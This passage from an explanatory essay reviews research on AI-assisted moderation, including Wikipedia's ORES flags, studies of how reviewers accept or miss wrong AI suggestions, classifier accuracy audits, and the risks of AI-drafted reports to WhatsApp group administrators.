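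TeBlunthuis and colleagues counted a revert as disputed when a third editor undid it. Disputes should have become more common if reviewers were simply deferring to the flags. For unregistered editors, the disputed share of reverts instead fell from 3.08 to 2.81 per cent at the "likely damaging" threshold and from 3.33 to 2.92 per cent at "very likely damaging". The researchers found no clear change at "maybe damaging", or at any threshold for editors without user pages. They also could not detect a difference between registered and unregistered editors in how flags affected disputes.

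The fall in the proportion of disputed reverts suggests that other editors found the extra reverts at least as acceptable as the earlier ones. But the orange flag raised the number of disputed reverts, because it led to so many more reverts. Of 1,000 edits by unregistered people near the "likely damaging" threshold, reviewers would revert about 335 without the flag and 502 with it. At the estimated rates, third parties would dispute about 10 of the 335 and 14 of the 502.

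Disputes are also an imperfect measure of mistakes. If the first reviewer reverted a good edit because of the orange dot beside it, a third editor could have seen the same dot in the list of recent changes and made the same mistake, or decided not to look further. Other mistaken reverts may have stood because nobody checked them. A flag that misled everybody equally could even lower the dispute rate.

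The large jump for registered editors does not settle the matter either, because it fits both the attention and deference explanations. Reviewers may seldom have opened those edits before the dot appeared, or they may have gone from trusting familiar-looking usernames to trusting the dot. That switch would also explain why the two groups have similar revert rates after a flag.

The user-page result is harder to explain by attention alone. ORES was somewhat biased against editors without user pages, so at the same score their edits should have been slightly less damaging than those of editors with user pages. But reviewers reverted their "maybe damaging" edits more than twice as often. Some reviewers may have judged the editor as well as the edit, although the two groups could also have differed in ways the study did not measure.

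Much of the effect probably comes from flags directing reviewers' attention. Reviewers cannot read everything, and widespread careless deference would probably have produced more disputes, even if some third parties saw the flags too. To measure the rest of the effect, researchers could ask experienced editors to judge reverted edits from both sides of each threshold without seeing the flags or usernames. Experiments that plant wrong AI suggestions test deference more directly.

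Thresholds create unfairness even when every reviewer is careful, because an edit just above the threshold gets far more scrutiny than an almost identical one just below it. TeBlunthuis and colleagues point to Huggle, a Wikipedia tool that sorts edits from most to least likely to be vandalism, as a possible alternative. Sorting removes the sudden change at the threshold, but reviewers who run out of time still won't reach the bottom of the list.

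### Too many flags or too few

Wikipedia lets reviewers choose between a broad yellow flag and a selective red one. An experiment outside moderation gives some idea of how such a choice affects the people checking. Xu, Lien and Höllerer (2023), in *Comparing Zealous and Restrained AI Recommendations in a Real-World Human-AI Collaboration Task*, had 78 professional annotators mark every face in a set of videos so that software could blur it. A single missed face could reveal someone's identity, so recall mattered more than precision.

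The researchers divided the annotators into three groups of 26. One group worked without AI. Another worked with a "restrained" AI, which drew boxes only around faces it had detected with high confidence. The third worked with a "zealous" AI, which also kept very uncertain detections and therefore drew more boxes around things that were not faces. All three groups annotated the same 24 half-minute videos, and the two with AI could accept, correct or delete the boxes it suggested.

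On average, a video took 1.05 hours to annotate without AI, 0.91 hours with the restrained AI and 0.73 hours with the zealous one. Annotators with the zealous AI also achieved higher recall than those with the restrained AI. The two groups' overall accuracy was almost identical, with F1 scores of 96.8 and 96.9 per cent, even though the zealous AI scored worse on its own. Both groups did better than annotators without AI, who reached 94.5 per cent.

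The zealous AI saved time because its typical mistake was easy to fix. An annotator could delete a false box from the whole video with two clicks, but if the AI missed a face, she might have to draw a box and adjust it over many frames.

After two to three weeks, the researchers withdrew the AI and gave everyone another 12 videos. Annotators who had used the zealous AI worked about as fast as those who had never had help. Those who had used the restrained AI were slower than both other groups, mainly because the less experienced among them struggled with difficult videos. The experienced ones had lower recall than experienced annotators who had used the zealous AI. Xu and colleagues suggest that annotators may have come to see the restrained AI's incomplete work as good enough and applied the same standard to their own.

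If the same thing happened in moderation, a selective tool could cause errors of omission even after a team stopped using it. Administrators who rarely saw a flag on a certain kind of insult might gradually stop looking for it. But the experiment offers only limited support for this, because the two AIs differed in more than their confidence thresholds. They used the same face detector but different software to track faces between frames, and the researchers had designed the zealous AI's version around the habits of human annotators. Either the thresholds or the tracking software could explain why one group did better.

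The tool's errors also have different consequences in moderation. The annotators were paid to check every frame, and a false box harmed nobody once they had deleted it. A false flag takes up an administrator's unpaid time and may lead her to punish an innocent member. Finding a message that the tool missed, however, could mean reading the whole chat.

A group might therefore want a tool that over-flags threats and home addresses, because missing one could be dangerous and an administrator can often recognise a false alarm quickly. Over-flagging would make less sense for the ban on party politics, because it could be hard to judge whether each complaint about the water supply breaks the rule, and missing a campaign message does little harm.

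### How accurate flags are now

Whether these effects help a community depends on how often the flags are right. An early test suggested that chatbots let too many rule-breaking posts through. *LLM-Mod* (2024) tested GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, on 744 posts, using the guidelines of nine subreddits. The model passed 554 of the 600 acceptable posts (92.3 per cent) but caught only 62 of the 144 that broke a rule (43.1 per cent).

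GPT-3.5 did best when a violation contained an obvious clue. It correctly flagged an r/AskHistorians question about what Alexander the Great would have conquered if he had lived longer, because the subreddit bans "what if" questions. It missed a post on a debating subreddit in which a user broke the rules by arguing for a friend's opinion instead of his own. Asking the model to explain the rules and define their terms first did not consistently improve its answers.

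The result is now mainly of historical interest, and the test also had weaknesses. Reddit does not provide removed posts through its data service, so the researchers wrote many of the violations themselves or had ChatGPT generate them. Only two subreddits supplied both acceptable and rule-breaking posts, so some of the difference in accuracy could reflect the communities rather than the model.

*The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test based on real moderation records. The researchers collected 4.3 million decisions from 24 subreddits that published their moderation logs. They gave six newer language models, including GPT-5 Mini and a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, a comment along with its subreddit's name, description and rules. They asked each model whether moderators should approve or remove the comment, then compared its answer with the final decision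 in the log.

The Llama model performed best. Its macro-F1 score, the average of its F1 scores for approvals and removals, was 0.61 on cases that human moderators had decided without dispute. The score fell to about 0.51 on cases where moderators had overruled one another. Random guesses on an even mix of approvals and removals would score about 0.5, so the model was almost no help in predicting how a dispute would end.

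About one in seven decisions in the logs belonged to a disputed case. Trolling and organised invasions by other communities were more common in disputed cases than in undisputed ones, because moderators had to infer the author's intent. Crude filters could also cause disputes. In one case, Automoderator removed a comment containing the word "entrenched" because a rule against discussing transgender topics matched the letters "tren". When people corrected a bot in this way, the text was often clear enough for a language model to judge too, and Llama scored 0.59 on such cases.

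These scores may understate how well the models would do in practice. The models were given only one comment at a time, without the rest of the conversation or the author's history, which moderators could consult. Moderators also often removed or restored an entire thread at once, which a model cannot predict from a single comment. The logs ended in November 2022, the sample consisted mostly of political and controversial subreddits, and the two proprietary models were small versions rather than their makers' most capable. A stronger model with more context could do better, but there would still be no single correct answer when the moderators themselves disagree.

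Unlike these language models, commercial classifiers usually apply the provider's general categories instead of a community's own rules. Hartmann and colleagues audited five of them in 2024 with more than five million queries. Accuracy varied widely even on Civil Comments, a collection of fairly long comments with mostly explicit hate speech. Amazon's service wrongly flagged 7.5 per cent of the harmless comments and missed 8.1 per cent of the hateful ones. Google's missed only 1.8 per cent but wrongly flagged 58.4 per cent. Perspective, the source of Needle's toxicity scores, wrongly flagged 3.3 per cent and missed 20.9 per cent.

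Hateful comments made up half of the test data. In the neighbourhood group, 20 of 1,000 messages break a rule. At the same error rates, Perspective would correctly flag about 16 messages there and wrongly flag about 32, so only a third of its flags would be right.

Perspective performed very differently on ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements that are either harmless or hateful without using slurs. It wrongly flagged only 1.2 per cent of the harmless statements but missed 75.4 per cent of the hateful ones. Google's service labelled 385 of 400 statements about Jewish people as toxic, when only 200 were. The audit also found that the services tended to flag people arguing against hate speech or reclaiming slurs used against their own group. Hartmann and colleagues think poorly chosen thresholds caused some of the errors, which a community could reduce by setting its own thresholds.

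The evidence on dialects is older and concerns other classifiers. Hartmann and colleagues cite research by Maarten Sap and others, which found that hate-speech labels were more strongly associated with features of African-American English than with those of English more typical of white Americans. A classifier can therefore flag a harmless message because it is written in that dialect. It is unclear whether newer language models make this mistake less often when they apply a volunteer community's rules.

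In a recent study, Thimma Krishnaram and colleagues compared 3,017 English posts with machine-made versions in a mixture of Tamil and English. They kept the two thresholds they had chosen for English, so any change in category came from the wording. The category changed for 26.5 per cent of the posts.

In the mixed-language versions, the share of harmless posts that the system wrongly flagged rose from 6.9 to 10.4 per cent, and the share of all posts sent for human review rose from 13.8 to 29.7 per cent. One harmless sentence, "Pacific Islanders are an indigenous racial group", passed in English but was flagged in a mixed-language version. The share of hate speech that the system allowed fell from 4.0 to 1.1 per cent, because it was more likely to flag mixed-language posts or send them for review, whether they were hateful or harmless. It sent 63.7 per cent of the versions written entirely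 in Tamil for review.

This supports the worry about mixed languages raised by the WhatsApp administrators, one of whom ran a housing-society group in Chennai, where Tamil is the main language. But the study used multilingual BERT, an older and much smaller model than today's chatbots, and trained it only on English examples. It also tested only hate speech, and its machine-made mixed-language text may differ from what people write. The results show that thresholds chosen for one language can fail in another, but they don't measure how often a current chatbot would misread a message in Chennai.

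Thimma Krishnaram and colleagues also tried a simple safeguard that sent a post to a person if its English and mixed versions received different outcomes. False flags on harmless posts fell to 4.6 per cent and missed hate speech to 0.3 per cent, but people had to review 35.5 per cent of the posts. A real community would also need software to translate each message to make this comparison, and the study did not measure the cost of translation or the errors it would add.

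## How often reviewers accept wrong AI suggestions

Sending a doubtful post to a person reduces errors only if that person notices when the AI is wrong. The Wikipedia flagging study could not measure how often reviewers notice, because nobody had established which flags were mistaken. Experimenters can measure this by planting wrong suggestions and counting how many reviewers accept. They have done so with company emissions figures and medical notes, but similar experiments on moderation are hard to find.

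### Undercorrection and overcorrection

A suggestion can be right or wrong, and the person reviewing it can accept or reject it:

| | The suggestion is right | The suggestion is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer accepts it | Correct decision | Undercorrection |
| The reviewer rejects it | Overcorrection | Correct decision |

The undercorrection rate, u, is the share of wrong suggestions that a reviewer accepts. An administrator undercorrects if an AI suggests deleting the joke about the councillor, which breaks no rule, and she agrees. The overcorrection rate, o, is the share of right suggestions that a reviewer rejects. An administrator overcorrects if the AI suggests deleting a real campaign message and she leaves it up because she is tired of false alarms.

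Each rate has its own denominator, so the harm they do depends on how often the AI is wrong. If w is the share of suggestions that are wrong, then

accuracy = 1 − (w × u) − ((1 − w) × o)

A hypothetical administrator accepts a third of wrong suggestions and rejects a sixth of right ones, using a system that suggests deleting every message it flags. With the threshold at 0.8, the neighbourhood group's system flagged 15 messages a week, three of them by mistake. She would delete one harmless message and leave up two flagged violations, for an accuracy of 80 per cent. With the threshold at 0.5, the system flagged 60 messages, 42 of them by mistake. She would delete 14 harmless messages and leave up three flagged violations. Her accuracy would fall to 72 per cent, even though she would still accept the same share of wrong suggestions and reject the same share of right ones.

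Neither rate covers messages the system did not flag. At the higher threshold, the system missed eight violations, and an administrator could miss all eight even if they rejected every wrong suggestion.

### Planted errors in emissions tables

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on both rates with 2,784 people in the United States, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant looked at tables from company reports and a greenhouse-gas figure that an AI had supposedly extracted from them, then decided whether the figure was correct. The researchers had prepared the suggestions by hand, imitating mistakes that language models had made on similar material. Experts had already established the right answers.

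Everyone saw the same ten tables. For the first three, the suggestions were either all correct or all wrong, to test whether an early impression of the AI would last. The researchers scored only the other seven, four with wrong suggestions and three with correct ones. Half of the participants had to type in the correct value whenever they rejected a suggestion, while the others only had to mark it as incorrect. Half could also earn a £0.75 bonus if they were among the most accurate tenth.

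Participants who had to type a correction made fewer corrections. They accepted more of the wrong figures but also rejected fewer of the right ones, so their overall accuracy was no lower. It was 68 per cent, compared with 66 per cent for the others, and the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics and the time they spent.

That result could still matter to a moderation team, because the scoring treated both kinds of mistake as equally bad. Suppose an assistant that mostly suggests deletions asks the administrator for a written reason whenever she overrules it. If she responded as the participants did, she would make about as many mistakes as before, but she would delete more harmless messages and leave up fewer violations. The balance also depends on how accurate the AI is. More than half of the scored suggestions were wrong, which would be a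 poor record for a real tool. If most suggestions were right, a fall in overcorrection would count for more.

A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had completed a survey on their attitudes to AI and automation. Those with less favourable views accepted fewer wrong suggestions. They also rejected more correct ones, but were more accurate overall. The pattern held after the researchers controlled for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent. Because they could not assign attitudes at random, some other trait may explain it. Participants who had not taken the survey performed much like those who favoured AI.

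The WhatsApp administrators who doubted that an AI could follow their members' jokes might therefore be good at checking its suggestions. But administrators who choose to switch on an AI assistant probably trust it more than those who refuse, so the people who review its suggestions may be those least inclined to question them.

Neither the bonus nor the AI's early accuracy made a clear difference. Beck and colleagues suggest that participants either arrived with firm beliefs about AI or judged each table afresh. The bonus may have been too small to matter, especially since only one participant in ten would receive it. Participants may also have been trying hard already, as some wrote to the researchers to express interest in the task. If they were limited by ability rather than effort, money would not have helped much.

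The type of error mattered far more. Participants caught 82 per cent of misread digits and about 77 per cent of figures taken from the wrong year or emissions category, but only 31 per cent of errors that required them to understand the rules for which figures counted. In another case the suggestion was right, but recognising this required knowledge of two ways to account for purchased electricity. Only 21 per cent of participants judged it correctly, and the rest overcorrected. On average, people spent about as long on wrong suggestions as on right ones (54 and 55 seconds), so review time may be a poor sign of whether a reviewer has noticed a problem.

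In moderation, a suggestion that names the wrong member or gives the wrong date is similar to a misread digit, and an administrator can catch it by checking the chat. Calling the joke about the councillor "campaigning" is closer to the errors that participants usually missed, because the AI could quote every word accurately and still misapply the rule. Many administrators wrote their group's rules, which gives them an advantage over the participants, who had just learned theirs from a short tutorial.

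The experiment also had no group that worked without suggestions. The participants who missed most of the errors about rules might have misapplied the same rules on their own, so the 31 per cent measures how well people checked the AI but not how much it misled them. Each person reviewed only ten tables, too few to show how fatigue affects reviewers.

### What clinicians accepted and what they missed

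A smaller study does include people working without suggestions. For *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making*, Levy, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) recruited 18 people with clinical training, from third-year medical students to medical school graduates. Each participant spent roughly eight hours annotating doctors' notes. They had to highlight every phrase that named something clinical, such as a symptom or a procedure, and label it with one of more than 400,000 concepts. The work requires judgement because doctors' abbreviations are ambiguous. "MS", for example, can mean multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis, mental status or medical student.

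In the second half of the study, most participants received notes in which the system had already highlighted and labelled the easier phrases, about three-quarters of the total. They could accept, change or delete each suggestion. Three people worked without these suggestions.

The median participant accepted 17 per cent of the wrong labels on highlighted phrases without changing them. Participants accepted more than 99 per cent of suggestions that were entirely right, so they hardly ever overcorrected. Individuals varied widely, with one person accepting 8 per cent of the wrong labels and another 58 per cent. Neither figure reflected how well that person had done in the first half. Marking some labels with a low-confidence symbol made no noticeable difference.

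Some of the accepted mistakes were easy to check. Ten participants let the system label a patient's persistent cough as "persistence", which the vocabulary defines as mental perseverance, although they could have read that definition by clicking a button. The researchers also gave five participants extra highlights that should not have been there, including one on the word "sister", and these participants kept a third of them on average. Nobody in the other groups highlighted "sister" or the other examples the researchers describe. In these cases, unlike in the emissions experiment, the suggestions appear to have caused the mistakes.

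Participants with suggestions also missed more of the phrases for which the system made no suggestion. They highlighted a median of 58 per cent of these phrases, compared with 74 per cent for people without suggestions. The comparison group of three is very small, but comparing participants with their own earlier work gives a similar result. On the same kind of phrase, people who received suggestions in the second half did 12 per cent worse on average than in the first half, and only one of them did better. Those who continued without suggestions improved by 4 per cent.

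This second result is an error of omission. The AI had not suggested "RV thrombus", a blood clot in the right side of the heart, so participants had to find the phrase themselves. Everyone without suggestions highlighted it, but only 46 per cent of those with suggestions did. The highlights elsewhere may have made the unhighlighted text look unimportant. The undercorrection rate excludes such cases because the participant had no suggestion to accept.

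Participants did not notice the change either. In a survey afterwards, all of them said the suggestions had made it easier to find the remaining phrases. One reported double-checking for phrases the system had missed, but the share of these that the participant found had fallen from 63 to 37 per cent. An administrator who believes she still reads the whole chat could be wrong in the same way.

In recordings, some of the faster participants dealt with all the suggestions first and then scanned the rest. A moderator could easily do the same. If the AI flags three insults in a long quarrel, she might deal with those and miss a fourth that she would have found by reading from the beginning. Participants with suggestions still found slightly more phrases in total, because the system supplied so many of the easy ones. The students in Skitka's study also did better overall with an automated aid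 but missed events it did not flag.

In the first half of the study, participants highlighted phrases themselves, and the system offered some of them a list of ten possible labels. These participants learned which phrases the system handled badly and usually searched the full vocabulary for those. For one group, the researchers then removed the correct label from some lists where it would normally have appeared. This group searched in 73 per cent of these cases, compared with 82 per cent for phrases the system usually handled badly. They found both the phrase and a correct label in 53 per cent of the altered cases, compared with 76 per cent for the other groups on the same phrases.

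The participants had learned sensible habits, but these failed when the tool made an unusual mistake. An administrator who knows that an AI often misreads sarcasm may check its flags on jokes carefully and approve its flags on spam almost automatically. She would then be most likely to miss a mistake in the spam flags, because she had learned to trust them.

### Experiments on moderation itself

The five moderation studies below address closely related questions, but none showed planted errors to volunteer moderators who were judging content from their own communities.

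Two of these studies concern hate speech. In *Explainability and Hate Speech* (2024), 25 professional moderators from Snapchat judged posts from a public dataset, and structured explanations made them faster. The gain in speed could mean that they understood the posts sooner or that they examined them less closely. In *Towards Conceptualization of "Fair Explanation"* (2023), researchers showed participants tweets that a detector had classified as hateful and asked whether each one was. Some participants saw only the tweet, while others also saw one of two kinds of explanation for the classification. All of them knew that the detector had flagged every tweet, so the experiment can measure the effect of an explanation but not the effect of the flag itself.

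A third experiment, reported in *AI Feedback Enhances Community-Based Content Moderation through Engagement with Counterarguments* (2025), imitated Community Notes, the system in which X users write notes to correct or add context to posts. Researchers gave participants feedback said to come from either an AI or a human expert, partly to look for automation bias. Another 1,354 people took part in an experiment that compared the quality of the notes before and after revision. Responding to comments on one's own writing is a different task from approving or rejecting a proposed deletion, though both involve deciding how much weight to give a machine's advice.

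Records from working systems have another limitation. They can show how often moderators departed from the AI's decision, but not what the same people would have decided without it. For example, Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Who should moderate 'toxic' online content* describes a study by Aviv Barnoy that used data from OpenWeb, a company whose moderation system is partly automated. The study linked the system's initial decisions on real comments to professional moderators' final decisions, and to 8,588 judgements by 863 registered users.

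The most informative of the five is *Power Echoes* (Li, Tu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 50 people, nearly all of them experienced users of Chinese consumer platforms, to judge disputes between customers and businesses from the review site Dianping. Half judged the disputes alone. The other half also saw a verdict and a reason that the researchers attributed to an AI. Each person made 70 judgements.

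The advice presented as AI-generated came from the site's own volunteer reviewers. The researchers used the reviewers' verdicts and selected their clearest reasons so that differences in quality between language models would not affect the results. Because the experiment was designed to supply good advice, it could not measure how often people accept bad advice.

The study did show that AI suggestions can change how people weigh other evidence. In some of the disputes, the researchers added a persuasive cue to one side's statement. Among people judging without AI suggestions, five cues shifted opinion towards the business: an appeal to platform rules, a threat, an offer of compensation, technical language and length. The suggestions strengthened the effect of appeals to rules but weakened that of the other four cues.

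People who saw AI suggestions also seem to have given weight to a web link that led nowhere. The link had no clear effect on people judging alone, but those who saw AI suggestions moved towards the business when it was present. One of them explained in an interview that citations seemed more trustworthy "given the verification by AI", although no AI had verified anything. The effect was small and each group had only 25 people, but a moderator who made the same assumption would stop checking evidence because she believed the AI already had.

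Li and colleagues also write that human moderators tend to rely too much on algorithmic suggestions, which they call the "algorithmic compliance effect". They cite a 2023 article by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, which is about public-sector decisions rather than moderation. The article may suggest what to look for, but public officials work under different rules and pressures from the volunteers who run a subreddit.

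### Crowdworkers, experts and volunteers

Automation bias does not appear in every experiment. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, reviewed research on AI systems that give people advice, often with explanations. They counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The count is approximate because their list of nine includes one paper twice and their more detailed breakdown adds up to ten.

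Of the ten studies that found the bias, five used paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who had no stake in their tasks, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Two others tested people with relevant expertise on tasks outside their jobs. One of these was Levy and colleagues' study, since clinicians do not normally label notes for a database. The other three tested experts on realistic tasks and found much weaker evidence of bias. All four studies that found no bias also tested experts on work that suited their roles. One of them, by Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues, specifically examined the decisions people made when an algorithm's scores were wrong.

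Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that much of the reported bias comes from participants who had little reason to check the AI's advice. That is plausible, but comparing different studies cannot establish it. The studies with experts also used different tasks and AI systems, and counting positive and negative results does not show how large the effects were. The bonus in the emissions experiment also does not fit the explanation well, because it gave people a reason to be careful but made no clear difference, though a small chance of winning £0.75 is a much weaker reason than responsibility for a patient. The pilots in the engine-fire simulation showed that expertise also has limits.

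Long-serving Reddit moderators resemble these experts in some respects. They chose the work, they know their community, and they have to deal with the members they wrongly punish. In the moderation logs that Alipour and colleagues collected, moderators often overrule software. When a bot acted first in a disputed case, its action was a removal 95 per cent of the time. Where a bot acted first and a person last, a person's approval directly followed the bot's removal in 93 per cent of cases.

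It is less clear how common these reversals are. The paper reports that bots had a part in 46 per cent of disputed cases, but also that 87 per cent of disputed cases began with a bot and ended with a person, which is hard to reconcile. Even an exact figure would not give an undercorrection rate, because the logs don't reveal which removals were wrong but went unnoticed. Most of this automation was also much simpler than a language model, and a moderator may find it easier to dismiss a crude keyword match than a plausibly argued suggestion.

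Other volunteers have less in common with the experts. The administrator of a family group may know everyone in it but have made only a handful of moderation decisions. She might review a flag on her phone at the end of a working day. Ziadeh and Knoche report that people who search through text or images can become mentally tired, and may then look only at what the AI has highlighted. People also rely more on AI when a case is neither obviously serious nor obviously trivial, and many disputes over a group's rules fall in between.

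Beck and colleagues warn that volunteers may behave differently from the paid participants in their experiment, but they don't predict how. Volunteers probably catch more wrong suggestions when these concern a member they know or a rule they wrote. There is less reason to expect them to avoid errors of omission, because knowing that a nickname is an insult helps only if the administrator reads the message that contains it.

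### When moderators disagree about what is wrong

The researchers in the emissions and clinical experiments could score each suggestion against expert answers. Moderators often have no such answers to check against. Alipour and colleagues found that about one decision in seven belonged to a disputed case, meaning that at least two moderators, human or automated, had taken conflicting actions on the same item.

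The share of comments that were disputed must be smaller, at most 8 per cent, because the 4.3 million actions in the logs concerned about 3.7 million comments and every disputed comment involved at least two actions. Recorded disputes may understate how much moderators disagree, however. The same totals imply that more than four comments in five received only one action, and nobody knows how many of those decisions a second moderator would have reversed.

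This makes it hard to tell when an administrator has accepted a wrong suggestion. Suppose an AI suggests deleting the joke about the councillor, one administrator agrees, and her co-administrator restores it that evening. Alipour and colleagues treated the last action in each case as correct, so by their standard the first administrator undercorrected. If her colleague had been on holiday, the joke would have stayed deleted and the same decision would have counted as correct.

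A more experienced moderator's view may not be a better standard. Across 11,587 pairs in which one human moderator reversed another, the moderator who made the reversal had served an average of 51 days longer. Alipour and colleagues interpret this as experts correcting less experienced moderators. But 51 days is a modest difference in logs that span five years, and seniority may give moderators the confidence or standing to overrule others, whether or not they are right.

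Researchers could avoid the problem by planting only mistakes that any moderator would recognise, such as a quotation from a message nobody sent or a reference to a rule the group does not have. That would give a reliable undercorrection rate for factual errors, but it would leave out errors in how the AI applied a rule. Participants in the emissions experiment usually missed errors of this kind, and moderators are more likely to disagree about them.

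An experiment can measure the AI's influence on disputed cases without deciding who is right. Researchers could randomly divide moderators into three groups and show them all the same joke. One group would see no suggestion, another a suggestion to delete it, and the third a suggestion to leave it up. If 50 per cent deleted it unaided and 80 per cent did so when the AI recommended deletion, the suggestion would have changed about three decisions in ten.

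No moderator in such an experiment would necessarily have made a mistake, since reasonable people could decide either way, but the effect on a community could still be considerable. Alipour and colleagues argue that disagreements help moderators set boundaries, establish precedents and reshape norms. If every moderator on a team receives the same suggestion and tends to follow it, the team may settle a disputed rule without discussing it or realising that its members would have disagreed.

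## What changes when the AI writes the report

An administrator who sees a flag on a message still has to read the message to find out what is wrong with it. If she gets a written report, she can decide without opening the chat. To write that report, the AI has to select the evidence, describe what the author meant, name a rule and suggest a response. A mistake in any of these steps can mislead an administrator who reads only the report.

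### Twelve hostile messages

Suppose Arjun and Vikram, two old friends in the neighbourhood group, play on opposite sides in the residents' cricket match on Saturday. That evening they spend half an hour in the chat insulting each other's bowling. On Monday the administrator receives this report: "Arjun sent 12 hostile messages to Vikram last week, including a threat. This breaks the rule against personal attacks. Suggested response: warn Arjun privately."

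Arjun did send all 12 messages, but the chat gives a different picture:

| The AI's choice | In the report | In the chat |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 12 messages from Arjun in a week | 12 messages from Arjun in half an hour, and 15 replies from Vikram, mostly insults and laughing faces |
| Intent | Hostility and a threat | Banter; "I'll finish you on Sunday" refers to the next match |
| Rule | No personal attacks | The rule exists, but no administrator has ever applied it to teasing between friends |
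| Response | A private warning | Nothing needs doing |

Leaving out Vikram's replies probably does the most damage. If the administrator checks the 12 messages against the chat one at a time, she will find that the AI quoted each one correctly, which may reassure her. Dates, which some administrators missed in Nayak and colleagues' mock-up report, would help a little. They would suggest that the messages belong to a single conversation, but she would still have to read the conversation to see that the friends were joking.

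The 12 flags also look like stronger evidence than they are. Suppose four in five of the AI's flags are right. If its mistakes were independent, the chance that all 12 flags were wrong would be 0.2¹², or about one in 244 million, and the administrator could safely assume that Arjun had attacked Vikram at least once. But if the AI misjudges the tone of a conversation, it will probably misjudge every message in it, so the chance that all 12 flags are wrong could be close to one in five.

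"Hostile" reads like a description of the messages, but it is a conclusion about Arjun's motives. "Twelve messages containing insults" would leave the administrator to ask why he sent them. Naming a rule narrows the question further. She may ask only whether an insult counts as a personal attack, which it does on a literal reading, rather than whether Arjun did anything wrong.

The suggested response can mislead her because it is mild. If the AI had recommended removing Arjun from the group, she would probably have read the chat first. A private warning seems minor, so she may send one just in case, even if she is unsure that he meant any harm. Changing the suggestion to a general reminder would not help much, because she would still be responding to a quarrel that never took place.

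### Explanations for moderators

It is hard to find experiments that plant mistakes like these in AI-drafted reports and show those reports to volunteer administrators. The closest test is *Explainability and Hate Speech*, the experiment with professional moderators from Snapchat. Each moderator judged 2,400 posts. A third of the posts came with no explanation, a third with a description of the rule the post had supposedly broken, and a third with the offending words highlighted and labelled, for example as the target of the abuse or as a dehumanising comparison.

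The explanations came from human annotators, because the researchers feared that a model's frequent errors would hide the effect of good explanations. They then deliberately added some errors. A tenth of the posts broke no rule, and another tenth broke one but came with a wrong explanation. One harmless post read "Women like me are scum? Shut up". The correct labels marked "Shut up" as a rejection of the insult, but the researchers deleted that label, which left only the insult highlighted. An AI would make a similar mistake if it counted Arjun's messages and ignored Vikram's laughter.

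Moderators took an average of about 18 seconds per post. Highlighting cut that by 1.34 seconds, or 7.4 per cent, while a description of the rule saved no time. Neither kind of explanation significantly changed their accuracy, even on the harmless posts or those with wrong explanations, so there was no clear sign that these moderators deferred to the software more.

This is encouraging, but the experiment made it hard to defer to the AI. The highlights appeared on the post itself, so moderators could hardly use them without seeing the text, and the researchers had told them to judge the post rather than the explanation. Some moderators said they still needed to read the whole post for context. With an AI-written report on 12 messages, however, a moderator can make a decision without reading the messages.

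The moderators also knew their platform's policy well. In a survey afterwards, 80 per cent said they looked at the description of the rule only when in doubt, and 12 per cent said they ignored it. A volunteer who wrote her group's rules might do the same and consult the AI's choice of rule mainly in difficult cases, where that choice is most likely to be wrong.

People with less experience may be easier to sway. *Explainability and Hate Speech* cites an experiment by Han Wang and others in which wrong explanations written by GPT-3 could change crowdworkers' minds about whether a post was hateful.

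### Drafted replies to patients

Medicine offers evidence on how people handle longer AI drafts in daily work. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies, published between 2023 and 2025, of language models that draft replies to patients' messages. Most used simulated or anonymised messages, but several hospitals tried the drafts in their working record systems. Clinicians there seldom used the drafts, and when they did, they almost always had to edit them before sending. Many felt the drafts eased their workload, although measured time savings were inconsistent.

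Frequent editing suggests that clinicians read the drafts, but it does not show that they caught the dangerous mistakes. A doctor could shorten a reply and soften its tone without noticing that it gives the wrong dose. In Levy and colleagues' labelling study, clinicians corrected most of the system's mistakes but missed some.

Fluent writing may make a mistake harder to notice. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a study by Kaur and others in which health professionals rated ten replies written by GPT-3.5 and ten written by doctors. They found the AI's replies more readable and more empathetic but not significantly different in accuracy, so a reader would have been wrong to take the better writing as a sign of more accurate advice.

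Another study in the review, by Tse and others, looked at messages written by patients aged 12 to 17 or by people writing on their behalf, such as parents. When someone other than the patient had written the message, GPT-4, which had access to the patients' medical records, recognised this 76 per cent of the time. The model is now several years old, and WhatsApp displays the sender's name, but an AI could make a similar mistake when a member forwards an insult to complain about it. The report might then name her as the person who made the insult.

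A doctor can check a drafted reply against the patient's record, and the patient can question it. Arjun would have less chance to object, because he would receive a warning but might never see the report behind it. Without seeing the report, he could not point out that the AI had left out Vikram's half of the conversation.

### Community Notes: AI drafts and human raters

On X, volunteers already judge large numbers of AI drafts. They rate one another's proposed notes in Community Notes, and since September 2025 outside developers have been able to run AI writers that propose notes too. X labels these notes as AI-generated, and only people can rate them. Li, De and colleagues (2025), three of whom worked on Community Notes at X, had proposed this division of labour a few months earlier in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*.

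A majority of "helpful" ratings is not enough for a note to appear in public. The algorithm looks for agreement between people who usually disagree, and its core predicts each rating as

rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ · fₙ

Here μ is raters' general tendency to call notes helpful, iᵤ is this rater's generosity, and fᵤ · fₙ represents how well the note suits the rater's viewpoint. The remaining term, iₙ, is the note's helpfulness score, which is high only if people like the note more than their generosity and politics would predict. If one political side loves a note and the other hates it, the viewpoint term accounts for most of the ratings and the score stays low.

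A WhatsApp administrator has no such safeguard. She may be the only person who reads the report on Arjun, and nobody with a different view of him has to agree before she acts.

Indicator, a publication critical of the change, found that just eight AI writers wrote 50.3 per cent of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. It objected that a project meant to broaden participation had come to depend on a few hobbyists and researchers. Keith Coleman, who runs the product at X, replied that people clearly valued the AI notes, because a growing number qualified to appear on the site.

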